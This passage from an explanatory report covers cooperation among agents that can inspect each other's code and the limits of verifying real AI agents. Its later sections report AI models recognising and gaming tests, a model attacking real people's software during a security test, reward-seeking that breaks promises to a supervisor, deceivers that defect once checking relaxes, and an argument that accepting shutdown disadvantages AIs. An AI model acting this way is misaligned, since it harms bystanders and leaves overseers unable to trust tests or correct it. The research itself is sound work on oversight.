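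The proof uses only one deviation from each player, in which she switches to a more profitable program that looks the same to the other player. Inspection can therefore fail even if it reveals almost everything. If Bill can see every line of Ann's program except the one that decides whether to cheat him, he is no better off than if he saw nothing. But he doesn't need to see everything, as long as no program that looks like hers would defect against him.

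Black-box testing, in which the examiner sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs, can't rule out such deviations. Suppose Bill tries out Ann's program in 100 practice dealings. If it defects at random in 1% of all dealings, it has a 37% chance of passing, and with 500 tests the chance falls below 1%. But a program that cooperates in every practice dealing and defects in the real one will pass any number of tests. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if a program can't distinguish the real dealing from a test, and they note that AI models that can tell when someone is evaluating them raise this problem.

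Oesterheld's program depends on the same condition, since running a partner to see what it does is a kind of test. In his model, the simulated partner receives the same input as the real one, so it cannot behave better in the simulation. On a real computer, the partner might be able to tell whether it is being simulated by checking the time or whether any money has moved. It would then cooperate in the simulation and defect when the payoffs were real.

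## Which dispositions win when agents can read each other

Several kinds of program can read a partner's code and cooperate safely, but they differ in how they treat other programs. For example, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, while PrudentBot exploits them. Researchers have tested which kinds would spread by putting transparent strategies into the same population and letting the successful ones multiply.

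### Danielson's reciprocal cooperators

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), two programs met only once, and each could recognise the other's strategy before acting. Strategies then multiplied or died out depending on how well they did.

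Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson saw no reason for a rational player to cooperate with partners who would cooperate whatever it did. He proposed a "reciprocal cooperator", which exploits unconditional cooperators and cooperates only with partners who would otherwise defect. Philipps compares a merchant who charges every customer a fair price with one who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain.

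Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that kindness to unconditional cooperators also keeps alive the defectors who exploit them. With the payoffs used earlier, everyone gets 2 in a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators. A rare defector gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 0 from everyone else, so defectors spread if unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this. They also get 3 from each unconditional cooperator, but they get 2 from each other as well, so they always earn more than defectors. The unconditional cooperators die out, leaving the defectors with nobody to exploit.

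Philipps likens this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. He thinks the argument fails when it is applied to people, as in a proposal to remove asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis will have nobody to attack. His objection does not change the arithmetic. Selection would still favour reciprocal cooperators over the kinder conditional ones if both were present with enough unconditional cooperators to exploit, but that is no reason to call the reciprocal cooperators good.

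Danielson also studied Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection, here a crash, is the worst outcome for both. Philipps points out that the players who do well in Chicken give way to tough opponents but stand firm against soft ones. If drivers can read each other's strategies, a bully can tell which opponents will swerve.

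### The 2013 tournament

Danielson designed his players to recognise each other. In 2013 the online forum LessWrong held an open Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which entrants wrote their own programs, and each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave every program a safe, built-in way to run its opponent.

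The tournament shows that having a partner's code is different from understanding it, especially when a stranger wrote the code and had no reason to make it clear. A single tournament isn't enough to conclude that reading code is useless.

### Eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues avoided this difficulty by working out mathematically what each pair of programs in a small pool would do. The main pool has eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and two, DUPOC and CUPOD, search for proofs about their partner. The other four run the partner against test opponents and respond to what it does. One of these four copies the way its partner treats an unconditional cooperator.

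Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random and applied replicator dynamics to each, using the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every population and made up at least 15% of it. Unconditional cooperators survived in 962.

Unconditional cooperators survived because, once the defectors and exploiters had gone, everyone got 2 from everyone else, so they did as well as DUPOC. As in the earlier example, they can make up at most two thirds of the population in equilibrium. DUPOC must make up the remaining third or more, or defectors could return.

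This outcome is much more benign than Danielson's, but it depends on which programs are in the pool. The pool did not include PrudentBot, which behaves much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. If PrudentBot can find the proofs it needs, it gets 2 from DUPOC and 3 from an unconditional cooperator, so it would spread in any mixture of the two. The pool did include EBot, which also exploits unconditional cooperators, but DUPOC exploits EBot.

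Whether DUPOC and EBot would cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. Duclaux and colleagues had first assumed they would not, so they repeated the simulation assuming they would. This time 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still in universal defection at the end of the run.

They also added two "trolls", programs that cooperate with everyone except one named target. The share of populations with full cooperation then fell from 100% to 97.5%. The harmful troll targets DUPOC but cooperates even with unconditional defectors, so they get 3 from it while DUPOC gets 0. If DUPOC becomes rare in such a population, it earns something only when it meets a copy of itself, and it recovers very slowly. Adding two more programs, one of which searches for proofs much as DUPOC does but isn't the troll's target, brought the figure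 back to 100%.

### How much the programs need to see

Next, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could find out about its partner. As in their general model, a program gets a list of possible partners, with a probability for each, and cooperates if it is sure enough that its partner is one it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call this required probability the program's caution.

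They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They tried two kinds of incomplete information. In one, partners that behave alike are hardest to tell apart, and in the other, partners with similar code are. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
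|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every population ended in universal defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. The only exceptions were a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled and about a fifth of meetings ended in mutual cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their partner exactly.

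So agents that can tolerate some risk of being cheated may need much less than complete inspection. This does not establish that half-complete inspection is enough, because none of the eight programs looks exactly like DUPOC but defects against it. A single undetectable deviation of this kind would end the equilibrium, however much else the programs revealed. The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

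### Nine written strategies

Glass replaced programs with short texts in plain English. In his game, one player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The dictator's text can make the decision depend on the other player's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

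Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. He values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43. A dictator who shares gives up only 0.68, while the other player gains 3.43. Sharing with five more players is therefore worthwhile if it persuades one more to share in return.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with me | 59.06 |
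| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but take from the selfish and from anyone who is generous to the selfish | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with other conditional cooperators | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share with strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
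| Intelligence | Share with strategies whose decisions depend on the other player in a complex way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did little better, because it shared with all nine strategies and only five shared with it, including its own copy. Mirror came first, beating Cooperation coalition by 0.05. The coalition gained 3.38 by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror did, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry refused to share with it. Chivalry refused because the coalition takes from Generous, so one strategy's retaliation on behalf of a third party decided first place.

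The choice of judge made little difference to individual decisions. Two other language models agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But the judge had to decide the outcome when two copies of Mirror met, because the rule is satisfied equally well if both share or both take. It chose sharing because it considered reciprocal strategies cooperative in spirit. In the formal games, Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but here cooperation depended on the judge's interpretation.

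### Enforcement and protection

To see which strategies would become common, Glass used a model in which a strategy's new share of the population is proportional to *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is its average payoff against the current population and β is the strength of selection. When β is 1 and all strategies start with equal shares, the population settles with Mirror at 20% and Selfish still at nearly 2%. When β is 20, only a few strategies survive in significant numbers, and there are two stable populations.

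Glass calls one of the two outcomes enforcement. In it, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up about a third of the population, and unconditional sharers die out. About 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to this outcome. In the other, protection, Mirror makes up 30% of the population, Chivalry 19%, and Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability 17% each.

Members of the enforcement population always share with each other, whether or not they have the same strategy, so each meeting is worth 6.87 to both, counting both roles. Generous gets 6.87 from Mirror but only 3.43 from each of the other two strategies, which take from it. It averages 4.58, less than the 6.87 the others get from each other, so it disappears. Selfish agents are already gone by then, and Generous dies out because the survivors punish generosity or refuse to reward it.

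In the protection population, the coalition fares badly. It gains 0.68 each time it takes from Generous, Anti-exploiter or Universalizability, all of which share with it. But when it meets Chivalry, each takes from the other, and the coalition gets 4.11 instead of 6.87, a loss of 2.76. With the population shares above, it averages about 6.69, compared with 6.84 for Generous. These payoffs imply that one Chivalry agent is enough to protect about four trusting agents.

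Enforcement usually wins because the coalition earns more at the start. In an evenly mixed population, the coalition can take from four strategies that share with it, while Chivalry can take from only two, so the coalition earns 0.15 more on average. When β is 20, this difference multiplies the coalition's advantage by 20 in a single step. Chivalry can win only if its starting share is at least about 10% of the population plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. Protection is also unstable if the players divide less than about 26 units, because Chivalry deters takers by refusing to share with them, and a share is then worth too little compared with what they gain by taking.

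Almost everyone who remains in either population shares with everyone else, and the two populations' total payoffs differ by only 0.3%. But the coalition and Chivalry always punish each other when they meet. Both cooperate with cooperators and refuse defectors, but they disagree about how to treat someone who is kind to everybody, so each takes the other for a wrongdoer. Glass suggests that encounters between strangers could fail for this reason even when neither side is selfish.

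### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code. They asked a dozen models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

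These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the programs came from a standard library and weren't written to mislead a reader. A program that cooperates for ten rounds may still defect in the eleventh.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a program, saw its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new one, ten times. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception wherever it helped, including in how their code looked.

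The agents played two games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, replicator dynamics led to a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. In this game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point.

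Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the difference comes from how hard it is to write a good cooperative program for each game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit for tat takes a few lines, resists exploitation and probably appears often in the models' training data. In the Coin Game, a program has to plan its moves and work out from its opponent's position whether it is being exploited. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the games. The payoffs also come from only ten runs for each pairing of one model's agents.

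Deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative agents, which wrote programs full of defences, only moderately. But a population of deceptive agents was stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so readable code did not eliminate them.

Most of the programs also stopped reading their opponents' code. Reading was most common in the first round of writing, when it was most useful because the agents had no record of how opponents had behaved. It became much less common afterwards, as the agents came to rely on that record. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler too, as agents replaced code analysis with variants of tit for tat.

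*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a related method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites one agent's program to suit its partner's. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. In such games the agents' interests largely align, so a partner has little reason to hide anything in its code.

### When checking takes resources

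In most of these simulations, reading another agent doesn't lower an agent's payoff. In practice, reading takes computing time. Frank's cooperators had to give something up to check a partner, and they stopped checking once they made up 75% of the population. The same thing can happen with readable programs. With the usual payoffs, a cooperator that doesn't read loses 1 whenever it meets a defector. If reading lowers its payoff by 0.05, reading stops being worthwhile when fewer than one agent in twenty is a defector, and defectors can then spread again.

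Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, studied a compromise between always and never checking whether a partner cooperated. Their agents play a repeated game of about 50 rounds and give up some payoff each time they check. A tit-for-tat player checks every round. A "trusting" player does the same until it has seen enough cooperation, then checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches its partner defecting, it goes back to checking every round.

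The more checking reduced a player's payoff, the rarer tit for tat became. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trusting players did best when the reduction was moderate, and including them in the pool raised the level of cooperation. When the reduction was very large, unconditional defectors became the most common type. Unconditional cooperators were almost absent from the Prisoner's Dilemma and were common only in milder games, such as those where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate.

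The pool also contained a deceiver, which cooperates until its partner trusts it enough to check less often, then defects for good. If the partner still checks a quarter of the time, the deceiver gets away with about four defections on average before it is caught, and then loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. If the partner checks only 4% of the time, it gets away with about 21. Perret and colleagues found that such infrequent checking reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in the milder games. They compare the deceiver to an AI system that behaves well until its developers stop watching it closely.

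These agents check what a partner has done, while the agents in Glass and in Duclaux and colleagues learn what a partner would do. An agent needs to read a program that never changes only once, so checking code could take less effort than checking conduct. But if the program's owner can update it, the agent faces the same choice between checking every time and trusting.

### What the winners have in common

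Where agents could understand each other, the most successful strategies were nearly always conditional cooperators. DUPOC, Mirror, the coalition and the reciprocal cooperator all cooperate with their own kind but not with unconditional defectors. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma played once, by contrast, defectors always win. Conditional cooperators did not have the same success in the 2013 tournament, where programs could not make sense of each other's code, or in the Coin Game, where cooperative programs seem to have been hard to write.

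The treatment of unconditional cooperators varies much more across the simulations. Reciprocal cooperators exploit them, DUPOC cooperates with them, the coalition punishes them and Chivalry defends them. All four policies can persist in a suitable population. An agent that treats defenceless partners well may therefore earn no more than one that cheats them, unless other agents penalize the cheating. Chivalry penalizes it in Glass's tournament, and so does the program in Duclaux and colleagues' pool that copies how its partner treats an unconditional cooperator.

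An agent's motives are also difficult to infer from a winning strategy. Glass extended his model to authors with different aims, some caring only about their own payoff, some about everyone's total, and some about both. All three groups mostly chose Mirror, Conditional cooperator or Cooperation coalition. Even the pure altruists had good reason to avoid Generous. When Glass made all the altruists submit the same strategy and let the other authors respond, Generous led to the second-lowest total payoff of the nine strategies, because self-interested authors exploited it. A partner who reads Mirror's text can learn exactly when it will share, but not whether its author was altruistic or self-interested.

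All these results come from small, hand-picked pools of strategies. Glass points out that no strategy can be best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write another that recognises it and treats it badly, as the troll does to DUPOC. He also banned secret handshakes, which excluded the parochial types that did well in Wang and Wu's model of partner choice. Duclaux and colleagues' random starting populations also favour newcomers, because each of the eight programs starts with an eighth of the population on average, whereas a new type would normally start as a tiny minority.

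Perhaps the most important omission is agents that try to mislead a reader. In Glass's tournament a strategy can't lie about itself, because the judge acts on the same text that the other players see. Duclaux and colleagues blur the information that programs receive, but none of their programs can choose what to reveal. Only Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents to write deceptive code, and those agents were competitive in one of the two games.

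## Whether today's AI agents can verify each other

In most of those simulations, the rules give agents accurate information about each other. In real dealings, an agent has to get this information from its partner, who may prefer to falsify it.

The idea that AIs could trust each other more easily than people do is older than today's models. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that they don't know everything about each other. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

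Dai returned to the idea in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and drew two conclusions. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on those laws to protect them too. And an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage. If Dai is right, easy cooperation between AIs could penalise them for accepting shutdown, which people have good reason to want them to do.

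The post doesn't explain how the AIs would come to trust each other. Readers suggested in the comments that an AI can show others its source code and exact memories, while a person can offer only stories. But showing code to a stranger is risky, because if Bill learns exactly how large a threat makes Ann's agent give in, he can make a threat of that size.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a way around this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. Each party puts a copy of itself into a sealed computer. The copies examine each other, send out a very short verdict, such as whether to make the deal, and are then erased along with everything they learned. Encryption might one day replace the sealed computer, since some methods can run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Bill could run his test on Ann's encrypted code, and she would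 decrypt only the yes-or-no answer. She would still have to trust him to test whether her agent is honest, and not whether it gives in to blackmail.

Sceptics replied that nobody had shown how an agent could prove which code it was running. Ann could put an honest copy into the sealed computer and send a different program to deal with Bill. More intelligent agents might find a way to prove which code they run, but they might also get better at faking the proof.

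Bill needs to know which program he is dealing with, what it will do, and whether it will still be the same program next week. Engineers have made far more progress on the first than on the other two.

### Which program is running

One method, hardware attestation, relies on the company that made the computer's chips. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software it loads, typically by computing a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the measurement with a built-in key. A remote partner checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the expected program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the same hardware encrypts the machine's memory so that even the data centre's own software can't read or change it. The GPU, the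 processor that runs the AI model, adds its own report and releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system called Omega that runs agents in this way. Its designers used a proof-checking program to show that if a report passes verification, the result came from a genuine Omega machine with the stated model and policy. The proof holds even against an attacker who can read, alter or block any message on the network.

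Attestation slows a model very little if its work is mostly calculation. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper chips ran such work at close to normal speed with protection switched on, and slowed mainly when they had to move a lot of data. However, the H100, a Hopper chip, leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but *The Serialized Bridge* found that on B300 machines a customer still can't verify the software that manages the links between GPUs. The largest models need many GPUs, so this gap affects the agents that people would most want to check.

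Both parties also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained a signing key could forge reports. Each report also covers only one machine. Ann can attest an honest program on one machine and run a dishonest one on another, so Bill has to make sure that the program he checked is the one that makes the decision.

Cryptographic proofs of inference show which model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip. Ann first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds her to one set of model weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Each time the model answers, she produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave that answer to that input. If she secretly switches models, she can't produce a valid proof.

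Until recently these proofs took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and repeats an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but one pass can cover the whole answer if Ann waits until it is complete. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, which comes to about 13 minutes for the same answer.

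The system in *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token on a model with 32 billion weights. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take between 31 and 48 seconds, although the model is more than twice as large. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Sable can't yet guarantee that its proofs keep the weights secret. FlashProve, another system from 2026, does keep them secret and works at a similar speed on a much larger model, though in tests with only 1,024 tokens.

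If Bill will accept a spot check, the work shrinks much further. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. But the lighter proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it can miss an error in a part of the calculation it doesn't reveal.

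Researchers are extending such proofs to a model's training. For a single challenge of 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proof that Ann had used a particular training method would be valuable if Bill knew which dispositions that method produces.

Most people who use AI models today send text to a company's servers and get text back with neither attestation nor proofs, so they have to trust the company about which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025) concluded that no software test could reliably catch a determined provider that substituted another model, and that secure hardware was the most robust solution.

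Tests have since improved. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sent 250 requests to each service and compared the spread of its answers with the advertised model's. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test distinguished honest services from those that always used a substitute. For the hardest pair to tell apart, the average p-value was about 0.005, meaning an honest service would seldom produce answers that differed this much from the advertised model's.

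A provider can avoid most of this risk by cheating rarely. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the difficult case and the economically relevant one. If a provider sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, there is an 8% chance that none of the 250 test requests reach it, and on average only two or three do.

### What the program will do

Even perfect proof that certain weights produced an answer doesn't show what they will produce next. FairBot could reason about its partner because the partner's code contained explicit conditions for cooperating. A neural network's weights come from training and contain no such conditions, and even the people who trained the network can't determine its dispositions by reading them.

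Inspecting code also has a general limit, because no checker can correctly report for every program whether it will ever cheat. For any harmless program P, someone could write another that runs P and cheats as soon as P finishes. The new program cheats only if P finishes, so a checker that always worked would also reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question in every case, so such a checker can't exist. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to all questions about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for every program.

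The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is right about many programs and gives no verdict on the others, and an agent that wants partners can use code that is easy to check. Strictly speaking, the theorem also doesn't apply to a network that gives answers of limited length, because someone could in principle try every input. This is infeasible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens.

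Researchers therefore look for partial evidence, some of it from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used interpretability to audit Claude Mythos 5.2 in 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal activity showed that it was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test had shaped a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier Claude models did so in 36%, 35% and 32%.

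Auditors can therefore detect some things that a model doesn't mention. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. A partner would need to know this, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test is less trustworthy than it appears from its transcript, while one whose suspicion affects only its choice of words may be just as trustworthy as it appears.

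Interviewing the model is easier but unreliable. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Bill would learn little by asking such an agent whether it would harm him, even if the agent wasn't trying to mislead him.

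*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions an overseer would like to ask about a model, such as whether it has an objective it would deny having, and whether it treats people differently once it has inferred something about who they are. Steinhardt proposes training a separate AI, using large numbers of experiments with the model, to answer such questions in a way people have good reason to trust. Bill would want the same tool for Ann's agent, but it was still a plan in July 2026.

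Even developers with complete access to a model argue from several kinds of indirect evidence, and a stranger who meets an agent for one transaction has much less evidence than they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (dispositions their developers didn't intend) that the company doesn't know about. It bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, what is known about the training, and an assessment of the models themselves.

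### Tests that the agent recognises

Behavioural tests are the most direct way to find out what an agent does, but they depend on the agent behaving the same way when the stakes are real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still act as it would have otherwise. Under Anthropic's written guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences were real. However, the test results look the same whether or not the model follows this guidance.

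For example, suppose that an agent cheats in 10% of dealings, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected one, it would almost certainly cheat at least once in 100 test dealings. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it cheats in only 0.4% of test dealings and has a 67% chance of passing all 100. The tester would then need about 1,150 test dealings, instead of 44, for a 99% chance of seeing it cheat. If the agent recognises every test, no number of test dealings will reveal its cheating, as in the theorem about deviations that a partner can't see.

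Testers can make their tests more realistic, but an agent may then also suspect that real situations are tests. This suspicion could make it behave better while it lasts, as fear of the gods might have done for the people Adeimantus described. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

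Training may produce agents that act well only when their actions will be scored. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model could score well because it does what its developers want, and another because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave identically and training favours them equally.

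*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a programming model that notices it could cheat by writing code that merely produces the answers the automatic checks look for. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it writes honest code instead. The developers get what they wanted, but the model's reason for being honest is like that of the shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats lose customers.

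To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that tries to do what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in both cases, while one that tries to score well should follow the grader's.

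Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An examiner who saw only the results for graders said to reward honesty would have judged the late version much more honest than the earlier one, although its honesty depended far more on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

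These versions came from a training run without safety training, so they don't show how a released product behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not replicate the effect. But Højmark and colleagues did find it in another model, gpt-oss-120b. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the model was trained to cheat for reward.

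Training on a wider range of tasks may not solve the problem, because a model that works out what each new grader rewards would still succeed, though one that relies on a single grader's habits would fail with others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains mathematically why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

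Højmark and colleagues' method comes closer to what a suspicious partner needs than an ordinary test does, because it reveals something about an agent's reasons. They changed the model's beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may realise it is being tested, as some did. But Bill can use the method only if he can retrain copies of Ann's model. She is unlikely to give a stranger its weights, though a sealed computer like Hanson's might let him run the experiment without keeping them.

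### Whether the program will stay the same

Attestation describes the software a machine loaded when it started, but an agent can change a great deal afterwards without any change to its weights. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools, such as access to a bank account. An agent that was harmless when it could only write letters may be dangerous once it can make payments. As a remedy, the paper proposes certificates that include a hash of the agent's list of skills. Where secure hardware isn't available, a partner can rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs. This check becomes more reliable with more repetitions.

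*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent run only if three checks pass each time: the model is the approved one, nobody has replaced its tools, and the hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives, matches that of the approved text. So far this is a simulation that compares values inside one program, without signed reports from hardware. If the agent passes a request to agents in another office or organisation, the design doesn't repeat the checks on them.

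A hash of the standing instructions also can't cover text the agent hasn't received yet. An agent reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents, and any of these may change what it does. Bill could insist on approving everything the agent reads, but then the agent would save him little work.

Exact checks also reject harmless changes. If Ann corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, the hash changes and her agent fails the check, as it would under Tennenholtz's exact-copy rule. A proof like FairBot's would avoid this, but nobody can yet produce one for a large network.

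Updates to the weights are harder still to judge, because training can change traits that nobody meant to change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under selection. When the trait is a property of the outputs themselves, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = covariance of *ω* and *s*

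where *s* measures how much of the trait an output shows, and *ω* is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If an update makes each flattering answer 1.1 times as likely and every other answer 0.9 times as likely, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. It doesn't matter whether flattery earned the reward or merely tended to accompany something that did.

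Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the user suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. If the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Ann could run such an update, truthfully report that she had only taught her agent arithmetic, and return it to Bill with a new tendency to agree with people.

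Bill would therefore have to repeat any audit after each update. A machine can recheck the program's identity in seconds, but auditing its dispositions requires a research project.

### What agents rely on now

Without a way to verify dispositions, agents and their owners use older methods, such as identity records that show who issued an agent or who is responsible for it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. Even with a perfect record, Bill would learn only whom to hold responsible for what the agent did.

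Ratings and logs record how an agent has behaved. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that standard formats for sharing such logs between organisations are emerging, but none is yet in broad use. A rating depends on what customers notice, so it rewards an agent for appearing reliable. It may also be worse evidence about an agent than about a person, because an owner can register an agent with a bad reputation under a new name or create many fake customers to praise it. A dishonest person in a village can't change identity so easily and has only a limited number of relatives to vouch for them.

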